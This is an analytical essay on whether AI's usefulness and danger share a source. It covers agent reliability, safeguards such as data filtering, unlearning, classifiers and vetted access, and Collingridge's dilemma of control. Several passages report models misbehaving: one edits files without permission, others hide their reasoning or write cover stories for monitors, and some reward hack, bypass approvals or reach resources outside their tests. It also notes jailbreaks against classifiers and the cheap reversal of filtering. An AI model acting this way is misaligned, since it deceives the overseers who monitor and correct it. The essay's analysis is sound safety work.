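Some AI is dangerous because it doesn't work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, sold by the medical records software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

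The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This predicted sepsis well in old records but was useless as an early warning on a real ward, because a doctor who has prescribed the antibiotics already suspects sepsis.

Fixing such a tool makes it both more valuable and less dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital sees 1,000 cases of sepsis a year. The tool misses 667 of them and doctors catch 80% of those on their own, so 133 patients go undiagnosed. A better tool misses 100. Even if doctors trusted it so much that they caught none of those 100, fewer patients would go undiagnosed than before. In the earlier example, greater competence raised total harm because the firm gave its agent more jobs and more important ones, whereas here the number of patients with sepsis stays the same however good the tool is.

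Better average performance doesn't always bring the reliability that would prevent this kind of harm. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. One of the measures was how consistently a model succeeded or failed at the same task:

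**consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks**

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time but differ in consistency. If one always completes the same 80% of its tasks and always fails at the rest, p is either 1 or 0 for each task and its consistency is 1. If the other succeeds in 80% of its attempts at every task, p is 0.8 and its consistency is 0.36. A manager can learn which tasks to keep from the first agent, but not from the second, because it might fail at any of them.

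Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability, which combines consistency with other measures, improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose quickly. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and barely at all in general-assistant work. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. Many models also did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

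Models made more progress on following rules. In the customer-service tasks, the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules, which fits the idea that competence reduces harm. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare, but exposing a customer's private data could do more damage than many incorrect refunds. The test had only 26 tasks and used an AI as the judge, so it can't show how often severe violations would happen in a busy company.

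The paper concludes that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest could be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. As the agent becomes more reliable, a firm can either keep a person supervising it and have fewer failures, or remove that person and save money. Greater reliability clearly lowers danger only while the agent's job stays the same.

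### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a general reason to expect value without much danger. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Greater capability leads to a loss of control only if the system first gains a lot of power and then acts against people. Many who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they focus on giving them good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power, which in the product for danger per use means holding down access and strengthening safeguards while capability rises.

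They expect buyers to do much of this work, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it. It would never get to run a factory, because organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has done well at less important ones.

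Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions and limiting a system's access to what its task requires. They don't want a person to approve every action, since that would lose most of the benefit of automation. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

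Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety is good for business is the driverless-car industry. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of the difference in outcomes.

That is probably right, but much of the pressure to be careful that the argument attributes to buyers came from regulators. Regulators took away Cruise's licence, and California, rather than Waymo's passengers, stopped the freeway rides in 2026. A week after the ban, Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation's role small but helpful, which seems to understate it, because the threat of losing a licence gave companies such a strong reason to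 be careful.

### Failures that buyers miss or don't pay for

Buyers are good at rejecting products whose failures are frequent, obvious and expensive for them. A firm will soon stop using a translation program that garbles every fifth sentence. But other failures can do as much harm without giving the buyer a reason to stop using the product.

Suppose a piece of software saves its buyer $1 million a year and causes $3 million a year in expected harm, so society would be better off without it. The table uses invented figures to show what a self-interested buyer would do in three cases.

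| Kind of failure | Expected harm per year | Buyer's own expected loss | Does the buyer reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors that the buyer pays for | $3 million | $3 million | Yes |
| The same errors, with other people bearing 80% of the cost | $3 million | $0.6 million | No |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $3 billion disaster | $3 million | $0.1 million | No |

The buyer's expected loss from the disaster is so small because a company worth $100 million can't lose more than that. The company would buy the software even if the law held it liable for all the damage. It would also learn very little from experience, since there is a 99% chance that ten years would pass without a disaster.

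Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets can fail in this way. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies, they point out, once cut corners on safety because the harm fell on other people, and regulation can stop this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. That works for errors that harm others, but liability alone isn't enough for disasters that would bankrupt whoever caused them. For those, governments would need to require insurance or approve the most dangerous uses in advance.

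Buyers can also miss ongoing harm. Social media companies use narrow AI to choose what appears in people's feeds. Critics blame these systems for many social ills, but the research is inconclusive, and the companies have had little commercial reason to wait for a clear answer. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with transport, where accidents are relatively easy to trace to a faulty product. Even a narrow system, then, can be hard to call safe.

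Deception is the hidden failure most relevant to loss of control. Early testing would expose a robot that steals paperclips, but not one that behaves well until the tests are over. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI to detect it. They may be right, but current tests are far from reliable, as the incidents with Claude Mythos Preview showed. A customer who relied on that model's test results would have been too confident.

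With misuse, the buyer may cause the harm. A hospital needs a tool that almost always works, but a criminal who attacks 1,000 companies may be satisfied with one that works on ten of them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely on defences outside the model. A model has no way to determine whether a persuasive email it is asked to write is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check the message and its sender for signs of fraud.

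One can accept their view of the economy and reject their view of safety, since the two rest on largely separate arguments. In May 2026 they replied to someone who did, and who thought that cyberattacks and biological threats justified extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies can release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues instead for resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks and accidents, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. That reluctance is a serious problem for the argument, because the slow repair of the flaws that Project Glasswing found shows that defences can be slow to catch up even when people know exactly what needs fixing.

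### How much of the money is in narrow systems

The more of AI's value these exceptions account for, the more they weaken the common-source claim. Even the statistical version would be doubtful if most of that value came from systems like AlphaFold and Waymo, but the exceptions would be minor if nearly all of it came from general agents.

Waymo provides half a million rides a week, or about 26 million a year. At an assumed average fare of $20, those rides bring in about $520 million a year. Even 100 times as many would bring in only about $52 billion, less than the hundreds of billions of dollars that Aguirre estimated in March 2025 were being invested each year in advancing AI. Aguirre argues that the largest companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour. That plan depends on systems that can do many kinds of work without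 much supervision.

Revenue is a poor measure of how useful some narrow systems are, however. Researchers can use AlphaFold's database for free, so little of its value to them shows up as revenue. Systems that select posts and advertisements probably earn more than any other narrow AI, but their disputed harms make them a doubtful example of safe AI.

The revenue from general agents is also hard to isolate. In the morning, a programmer might approve every change an AI makes, then let it work alone overnight under the same subscription. Company accounts that report subscriptions or total sales don't show how much of the money comes from autonomy. A useful estimate would need records of how customers use the models, including how often a person approves the work.

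Most likely, narrow systems still provide a good deal of AI's value, while general systems attract most of the money that companies spend on creating more. If so, the exceptions considerably weaken the common-source claim when it is applied to all AI, but much less when it is applied to what the leading AI companies are trying to build. The balance could also shift further towards general systems as they catch up with specialised models in fields such as protein design, because a laboratory might prefer one general model to several specialised tools. The laboratory would then take on the hazards of a general model for work that a safer tool could have done, unless developers can remove the dangerous abilities and keep the rest.

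## Attempts to keep the useful abilities and remove the dangerous ones

Developers can keep hazardous texts out of the training data, alter a model after training, screen users' requests, or restrict who may use the model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists all of these as current practice. A more radical option is to design a system that lacks autonomy or generality.

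Removing an ability takes it away from customers who need it, and may also unintentionally damage related abilities. Researchers mostly measure this unintended damage, but the experience of 2026 suggests that customers mind losing the removed ability more.

### Filtering the training data

A model can't recite text it wasn't trained on. To test how much leaving out dangerous texts limits a model, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several language models from scratch, some with texts related to biological threats and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

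The researchers had another AI list key terms from 24,453 documents. A simple search then passed about 92% of the training documents, those that contained fewer than two of the terms. The strict filter discarded the rest. A milder version, used only in the final stage of training, instead sent the documents that failed the search to a small AI model that tried to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. It discarded 5% of the documents in that stage, while the strict filter discarded 9%. The AI part of the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

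The standard multiple-choice test, which covers harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, can overstate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when blind guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They found that filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

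The filtered models also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore it, over ten times as many steps as the best methods applied after training could withstand. This protection is modest in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power to reverse the safeguard would cost less than $100. The remaining obstacles are expertise and suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think the data could cost tens of thousands of dollars to collect.

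Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it, which limits filtering's value for agents that can search the web. But a company that runs its own model can benefit from this. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving the hazardous knowledge out of the model and giving only trusted users a version connected to a database of that knowledge.

Maiwald and colleagues studied specialised models that predict the properties of proteins. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, with viral proteins either included in the training data or filtered out, and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on protein function. The unfiltered models' predictions for viral proteins improved a good deal from the smallest model to the largest. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.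 Filtering would therefore have almost no effect on someone studying human enzymes, but it may greatly hinder someone designing a vaccine. About $80 of computing power restored what filtering had removed, even for the largest model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) similarly warns that filtered biology models may keep or regain hazardous abilities.

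Removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents can preserve more of the knowledge related to a dangerous topic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such a topic and tried to remove it while keeping biology. With their method, a biology article lost only its medical passages. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents was less effective, with results matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

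The experiment showed that a topic can be easy to remove from a model, but the resulting model would fail as a product because so many people want to ask about their health.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies filter their training data. Anthropic has described an experiment that removed information about weapons of mass destruction from training data, and OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training.

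### Unlearning and removable modules

With filtering, a developer has to decide before training what a model mustn't know, and changing that decision may mean training again. Unlearning starts from a finished model. In one method, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model a little more on two sets of texts. This training aims to preserve the model's internal activity on ordinary texts and to change it so much on hazardous texts that the model can no longer make sense of the subject.

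O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody altered the model. It also stopped the model from using hazardous information given to it, which filtering couldn't do. But further training quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the training text was harmless and unrelated. Methods like circuit breaking seem to suppress knowledge without deleting it. The Singapore Consensus reports that the best unlearning methods resist only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, and that they also prevent some good uses of the knowledge.

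Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method that puts hazardous knowledge in removable parts of a model. GRAM adds a separate module of extra neurons for each hazardous topic. When the model is trained on virology text, only the virology module changes. The developer can later delete that module from the public version and keep it in a version for a biosecurity laboratory. With four topics, one training run yields 16 (2⁴) versions of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) points out that training a separate model for each version would be prohibitively expensive at the largest scale.

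In experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data and didn't harm general performance. Earlier methods were less efficient. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model fully trained with one of them performed about as well as a model trained on lightly filtered data had after 20% of its training.

Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any product. The experiments measured how well models predict text, which is only an indirect measure of what they can do. A model without its cybersecurity module might predict security articles badly and still work out an attack from its knowledge of programming. Anthropic warns that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Hacking is an obvious candidate because repairing software overlaps so much with attacking it.

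### One model sold as two

For its strongest models of 2026, Anthropic relied heavily on safeguards outside the model. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. By June about 150 organisations had received it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Anthropic had said it hoped to release such abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough.

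On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable. When a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). Fable also gave worse answers about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

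Users lose less from a fallback to a weaker model than from a refusal, because Opus 4.8 can still do a lot. The fallback is one way to follow the Singapore Consensus, which recommends matching a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of each use.

In Anthropic's tests, where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, Fable made no progress on hacking tasks. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

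Within days, on 12 June, the US government responded to a jailbreak by applying export controls to both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The weakness in the security safeguards had left even customers who never asked about security without access for nearly three weeks.

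### Who loses the 5%

Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of Fable's sessions on average, but this average reveals little about which users were affected. In a hypothetical case, biologists account for 300 of every 10,000 sessions, and 270 of those fall back to the weaker model. If another 230 sessions from other users also fall back, the overall rate is 5%, but biologists lose the new model in 90% of their sessions and other users in about 2%.

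The real distribution was probably uneven in much the same way, because Anthropic had set most biology and chemistry requests to fall back. Researchers objected soon after the launch (pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*). Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

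In August, a revision to Fable's biology safeguards cut the number of biology requests rerouted to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask Fable to interpret laboratory results or explain a symptom with far fewer interruptions. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

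The two groups of requests differ in how easily a classifier can tell good uses from bad. A question about a child's fever has little to do with weapons. A request for help growing a virus might come from someone making a live vaccine, which requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A better classifier can avoid misclassifying the fever question as dangerous, but it can't determine from a request for help growing a virus what the sender plans to do with it.

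From September, Fable 5.1 could look for software flaws but not develop attacks that exploit them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimated that users of its coding product would see about 60% fewer security interventions per session.

| Release or revision | What users gained | What still went to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | A Mythos-class model on general sale | Hacking and most biology and chemistry |
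| Revised safeguards, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer security interventions; searching for flaws | Developing attacks, testing systems by breaking into them, and life-science research |

The September release also provides a rare measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance on other work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to security safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to security.

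Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, 8.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 52.3%. The safeguards lowered the score by 5.1 points, which removed about three fifths of that lead. For a customer deciding whether to pay more for Fable, the loss is more relevant as a share of the lead than as a share of the total score. However, this is only one test, and a coding test will trigger security classifiers more often than most office work does.

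### Access for vetted users

A vaccine developer and an attacker can make the same request, so a company can check the person instead of the request. Anthropic described in 2025 how it exempted some users from its classifiers after examining whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. In 2026 it set up formal programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The other safeguards still apply to members, so a biologist who gets help with advanced virology doesn't also get help with hacking. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for security specialists, according to Axios.

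Vetting users preserves the most value when it is applied to dangerous abilities, because a few thousand specialists may account for most of the legitimate need for one. It disadvantages foreigners and people who can't easily prove who they are, such as independent researchers and new companies. A laboratory in Nairobi might have as good a reason to study a virus as one in Boston, and need more help. In September Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations, although it planned to include others. By November it had expanded both programmes.

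The safeguards also reduced privacy. Anthropic at first required 30 days' storage of all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. A hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality rules might have been unable to use these models. In September the company relaxed the requirement for eligible customers while it prepared a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

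### Giving up autonomy or generality

Classifiers and vetting are meant to stop people from misusing a system. They would have done little to stop the early version of Mythos Preview that found a way to edit files without permission, because its user had asked for something ordinary. To prevent this kind of harm, developers have to change how the system acts or limit what it can access.

The Singapore Consensus describes a line of research for limiting each of the three traits. Developers can limit autonomy by confining an agent to a closed environment, or sandbox. They can limit generality through unlearning, and intelligence by using less capable models for simple jobs. The sandbox protects most directly against loss of control, but it makes the agent less useful to the firm, because an agent that can't reach the live system can't repair it. The Consensus acknowledges that methods for avoiding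 hazardous capabilities aren't always reliable or competitive in practice.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed a more thorough change. Their "Scientist AI" would understand the world without having goals of its own or taking actions, so it would lack autonomy but keep its generality and much of its competence. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data. Another would answer questions by weighing those theories, and would report how uncertain it was.

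Scientist AI could also guard an ordinary agent. Before each action, it would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over its theories:

**chance of harm = sum of (probability of each theory × chance of harm if that theory is true)**

Suppose an agent wants to delete some old records. There is a 90% probability that nobody needs them, in which case deleting them has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. There is a 10% probability that they are the only copy an auditor will accept, in which case the chance of harm is 40%. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4%. If the firm's limit is 1%, the guard blocks the deletion. A system that considered only the more likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed the deletion.

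A strict limit will also block many harmless actions, which someone then has to review or do without. The guard has to predict the consequences of an action at least roughly as well as the agent does, or it will miss subtle harms. Scientist AI used alone would lack the economic advantages of agents, a loss for nearly everyone who wants work done rather than just advice. It also would not prevent misuse by itself, because an accurate answer about a virus is as useful to an attacker as to a doctor. The 2025 proposal was a research plan, and the hard part is showing that a very capable system trained this way would have no goals.

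### When removal is cheap

These cases suggest that removing a dangerous ability sacrifices little usefulness when the danger lies in a topic few customers need, and much more when many customers need it. They also suggest that removal is hardest when the danger lies in planning and persistence.

Blocking requests for help designing a nuclear warhead loses very little business, because few paying customers need such help. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from innocent ones. The hardest part was sharing information between an agency that had to protect secrets and a company that had to protect its users' data. Blocking requests about virology and security gives up much more useful work, as the complaints about Fable show. Separating useful planning from dangerous planning is harder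 still, because an agent uses the same persistence to finish a legitimate job as to get around a restriction.

A company loses more by removing an ability that many customers want, but whether it can remove the ability at all depends on how much it overlaps with others. Medicine was easy to filter out although a great many people need it, while some hacking skills may be hard to remove even if only a few specialists want them. Better engineering can also reduce the loss. When Anthropic learned to separate finding flaws from exploiting them, defenders regained part of what they had lost in June.

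Developers may not have to remove a model's ability to plan if they can remove its inclination to misuse that ability. Filtering training data seems poorly suited to removing the inclination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. They suspect that a model needs precise facts from a small set of documents to help with a weapon, but needs no particular facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

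*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies an idea like GRAM's to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. In small training environments, models trained this way didn't cheat once the removable part was gone, and they still got better at the task. Penalising cheating directly failed to eliminate it in five of the environments. The models also trained on some examples where cheating was impossible, which may explain part of their improvement.

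Large models show a similar but less complete improvement. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 cheated less in training than Mythos 5, and was significantly less likely to try to use resources outside its test environment when it faced an impossible task. Mythos 5.1 was also the more capable model, so the better behaviour didn't come from making it worse at planning. But it could still sometimes bypass approvals, and Anthropic's tests covered very long tasks and groups of agents less well. Testers can check whether a model lacks knowledge of a topic by asking it questions, but when they test for an inclination, good behaviour may only mean that the test didn't include a situation that would trigger it.

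### Misuse, loss of control and open models

The table below compares what each method does about the two main sources of danger and what happens to that method when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download.

| Method | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control | After open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes knowledge an attacker would need | Little, since planning remains | Survives, but others can reverse it at modest cost |
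| Unlearning | Suppresses the same knowledge | Little | Easily reversed |
| Classifiers and fallback models | Keep dangerous requests from the strongest model | Little when the request is innocent | Users can leave them out |
| Vetted access | Limits dangerous abilities to trusted people | Little, since a trusted user's agent can still go wrong | No longer possible |
| Sandboxes | Some, if the provider runs them | Limit the damage an agent can do | Each user decides whether to have one |
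| Scientist AI | Little by itself | Removes goals and actions, if it works as planned | Others could build an agent around it |

Most of the safeguards companies have deployed against catastrophe therefore address misuse. The methods that most reduce the risk of losing control either restrict the agent's work or are still being researched.

Open models weaken the defences against misuse even when the company that built those defences does everything right. The Singapore Consensus estimated in July 2026 that open models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Once an open model can do what Fable's classifiers block, an attacker can use that model instead. The classifiers would still inconvenience Anthropic's customers but would protect the public much less. Anthropic also tries to stop distillation because a rival could release the copied abilities without safeguards. Filtering is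 the only method in the table that stays with a downloaded model and offers real resistance, so it matters that it reduces general performance only slightly.

Open models affect the risk of losing control less directly. They don't make Anthropic's own agents harder to contain, but they let many more people decide how much access to give a capable agent, and some of them will be careless. If someone later discovers a dangerous inclination in the model, nobody can recall the copies. However, outside researchers can examine an open model's internal workings and may find such an inclination sooner than its developer would.

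A safeguard can still be worthwhile even if an open model will make it obsolete within a year, provided defenders use the time. Biologists and security specialists gave up a lot in 2026 to provide that time, but repairs have lagged far behind Project Glasswing's discovery of flaws.

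## Whether warning signs arrive before stopping becomes expensive

Buying time helps only if people learn about a danger while they can still easily change course. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that this is hard to do. While a technology is new, people can easily change or abandon it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

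*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains both halves of the dilemma. A new technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only once large numbers of people use it. By then, companies and customers have adjusted to it and have an interest in keeping it.

Collingridge didn't think the problem was hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) points out. He suggested keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and managing how entrenched they become. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few large ones.

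### What a shared cause adds

In Collingridge's account, knowledge and dependence both grow as people use a technology. A cautious government could therefore let a small group use it for several years and learn about the harms before everyone else came to rely on it.

According to the common-source claim, the same capabilities lead to both the warning signs and the expense of stopping. Suppose an AI agent becomes good enough to run a company's servers for a week without supervision. It can now do the kind of damage that would reveal its faults, and it is the first agent worth reorganising the IT department around, which would make it expensive to stop using. Studying a weaker agent would have been safer, but would have taught the company little about how the stronger one behaves.

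If that is right, people can't avoid the dilemma by learning everything they need from weak systems before they build strong ones. But they could still test a strong system before releasing it widely, because people can't come to depend on even a capable system until they have access to it. So the claim about timing depends heavily on whether small-scale tests can reveal the harms that matter.

### When the signs appear

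Tests reveal common and obvious failures. If someone can recognise a failure in a share r of tasks, the chance that a test of n tasks reveals it at least once is:

**chance of a sign = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ**

The table applies this to a developer that runs 10,000 test tasks and then releases a model that does a million tasks a day. The figures are invented and assume the model behaves the same in tests as in use.

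| How often someone recognises the failure | Chance that the tests reveal it | Average wait after release |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tasks | Over 99.99% | Under two minutes |
| Once in 100 million tasks | 0.01% | 100 days |
| Once in a billion tasks | 0.001% | Nearly three years |

In the top row, the warning sign comes before anyone depends on the model. In the middle row, it comes while firms are building the model into their work, and in the bottom row, it probably comes after they have finished. The failure in the bottom row could happen as often as once in every million tasks and go unrecognised 999 times out of 1,000.

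Hacking ability is the clearest example of a danger that tests can reveal early. Testers know what a cyberattack looks like and can ask a model to attempt one. This is how Anthropic knew enough to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale. Biologists had a similar advantage in the early 1970s, when some experts feared that the first experiments combining DNA from different organisms might release something catastrophic. Researchers accepted a moratorium while they assessed the risk, then continued under stricter laboratory rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the ease of stopping such research partly to public funding and to the small, close-knit community of scientists. The article adds that these successes may have been luck, because nobody could reliably calculate the risk beforehand.

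Other harms appear only in use, because they depend on how people respond to a technology. Smartphones affect road safety because people look at them while driving, which testing the phone alone wouldn't reveal. People grow more dependent on the technology as evidence of such harms accumulates, and a company may then ignore that evidence. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Meta's own research found that Instagram was significantly harming teenagers' mental health, yet the company kept features it knew to be addictive. If that account is right, Meta was best placed to see the harm but also had the most to lose by acting on it, though how much harm social media causes is still disputed.

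The hardest environmental problems of the past half-century mostly involved harms that nobody had known to look for. Scientists discovered in the 1950s that car exhaust produced smog in Los Angeles, and in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, could destroy the ozone layer. By then, both cars and the chemicals were in wide use. New findings were also uncertain at first, so sincere scientific doubt mixed with objections from companies that stood to lose money.

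With AI, the system itself may also hide the evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to sources who spoke to Axios, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than their developers to be able to trick them. If so, greater capability would make people depend on a model more and also make its failures harder to recognise, moving a failure down the table. The common-source claim would then imply that warning signs come too late, which is worse than if they arrived at the same time as dependence.

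Whether warning signs arrive before stopping becomes expensive depends on whether testers know what to look for, whether the tests resemble real use, and how quickly firms come to rely on the model. The first two conditions are usually easier to meet for misuse than for loss of control. Testers can ask a model for an attack, but they can't learn just by asking how it will behave in the third week of a job when it thinks nobody is watching. Anthropic's automated tests, for example, missed some of Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour.

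People can sometimes control a risk even when warning signs come late. Serious accidents at nuclear power stations and in civil aviation are too rare for most operators to learn from their own experience, so regulators and engineers build in several layers of protection in advance. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts both industries as successes. But they have a limited number of sites or standardised designs, technically competent operators, and broad political support for strict control. The leading AI companies could meet the first two conditions, but the millions of people and businesses that use their models can't.

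### What exactly stops

"Stopping AI" can mean withholding a new model, halting training of stronger ones, or withdrawing a model that people already use. A planned pause on the next model and a forced withdrawal of the last one cost very different amounts, although *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, observes that they can look alike from outside.

| What stops | What people give up | Example from 2026 |
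|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | The extra benefit of the new model, while the old one stays available | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale |
| Training of stronger models | Gains from all the models that would have followed, and some of the investment made for them | Anthropic delayed training a model to improve security |
| Use of an existing model | Work that the model is doing now, plus the expense of switching | The Pentagon removed Claude from its systems |

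Customers lose something they already have only when a developer withdraws a model. If the developer instead holds back a better version, a hospital that uses AI to write up its notes can keep doing so. It has little reason to complain about missing an improvement it has never seen.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how much more it would cost to withdraw every model than to withhold only new ones. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Withdrawing every model for the third quarter would have cost the company $17 billion in sales. If all of the quarter's growth came from new models, withholding them would have cost $5.4 billion, or about a third as much. The loss that quarter would probably have been smaller, because some growth must have come from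 new customers for older models. But losses could have continued into later quarters if customers who left for a rival didn't come back.

Withholding a model is also the least complete way of stopping. Mills reports a debate within the leading companies about whether to keep future models for internal use instead of selling them. That would reduce misuse by outsiders, but as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company could still lose control of a model that writes the company's software and runs its experiments.

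A company can also come to depend on a model before any customer sees it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reads its stock market filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If a company's researchers need the latest internal model to keep up, switching that model off would set the company back even if the model earns no public revenue.

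### The price of a year's delay

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A government that withdrew all of Anthropic's models would have interrupted about 12 times as much paid business in the later quarter as in the earlier one.

With steady growth, the effect of a late warning is easy to calculate:

**revenue when the sign arrives = revenue now × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)**

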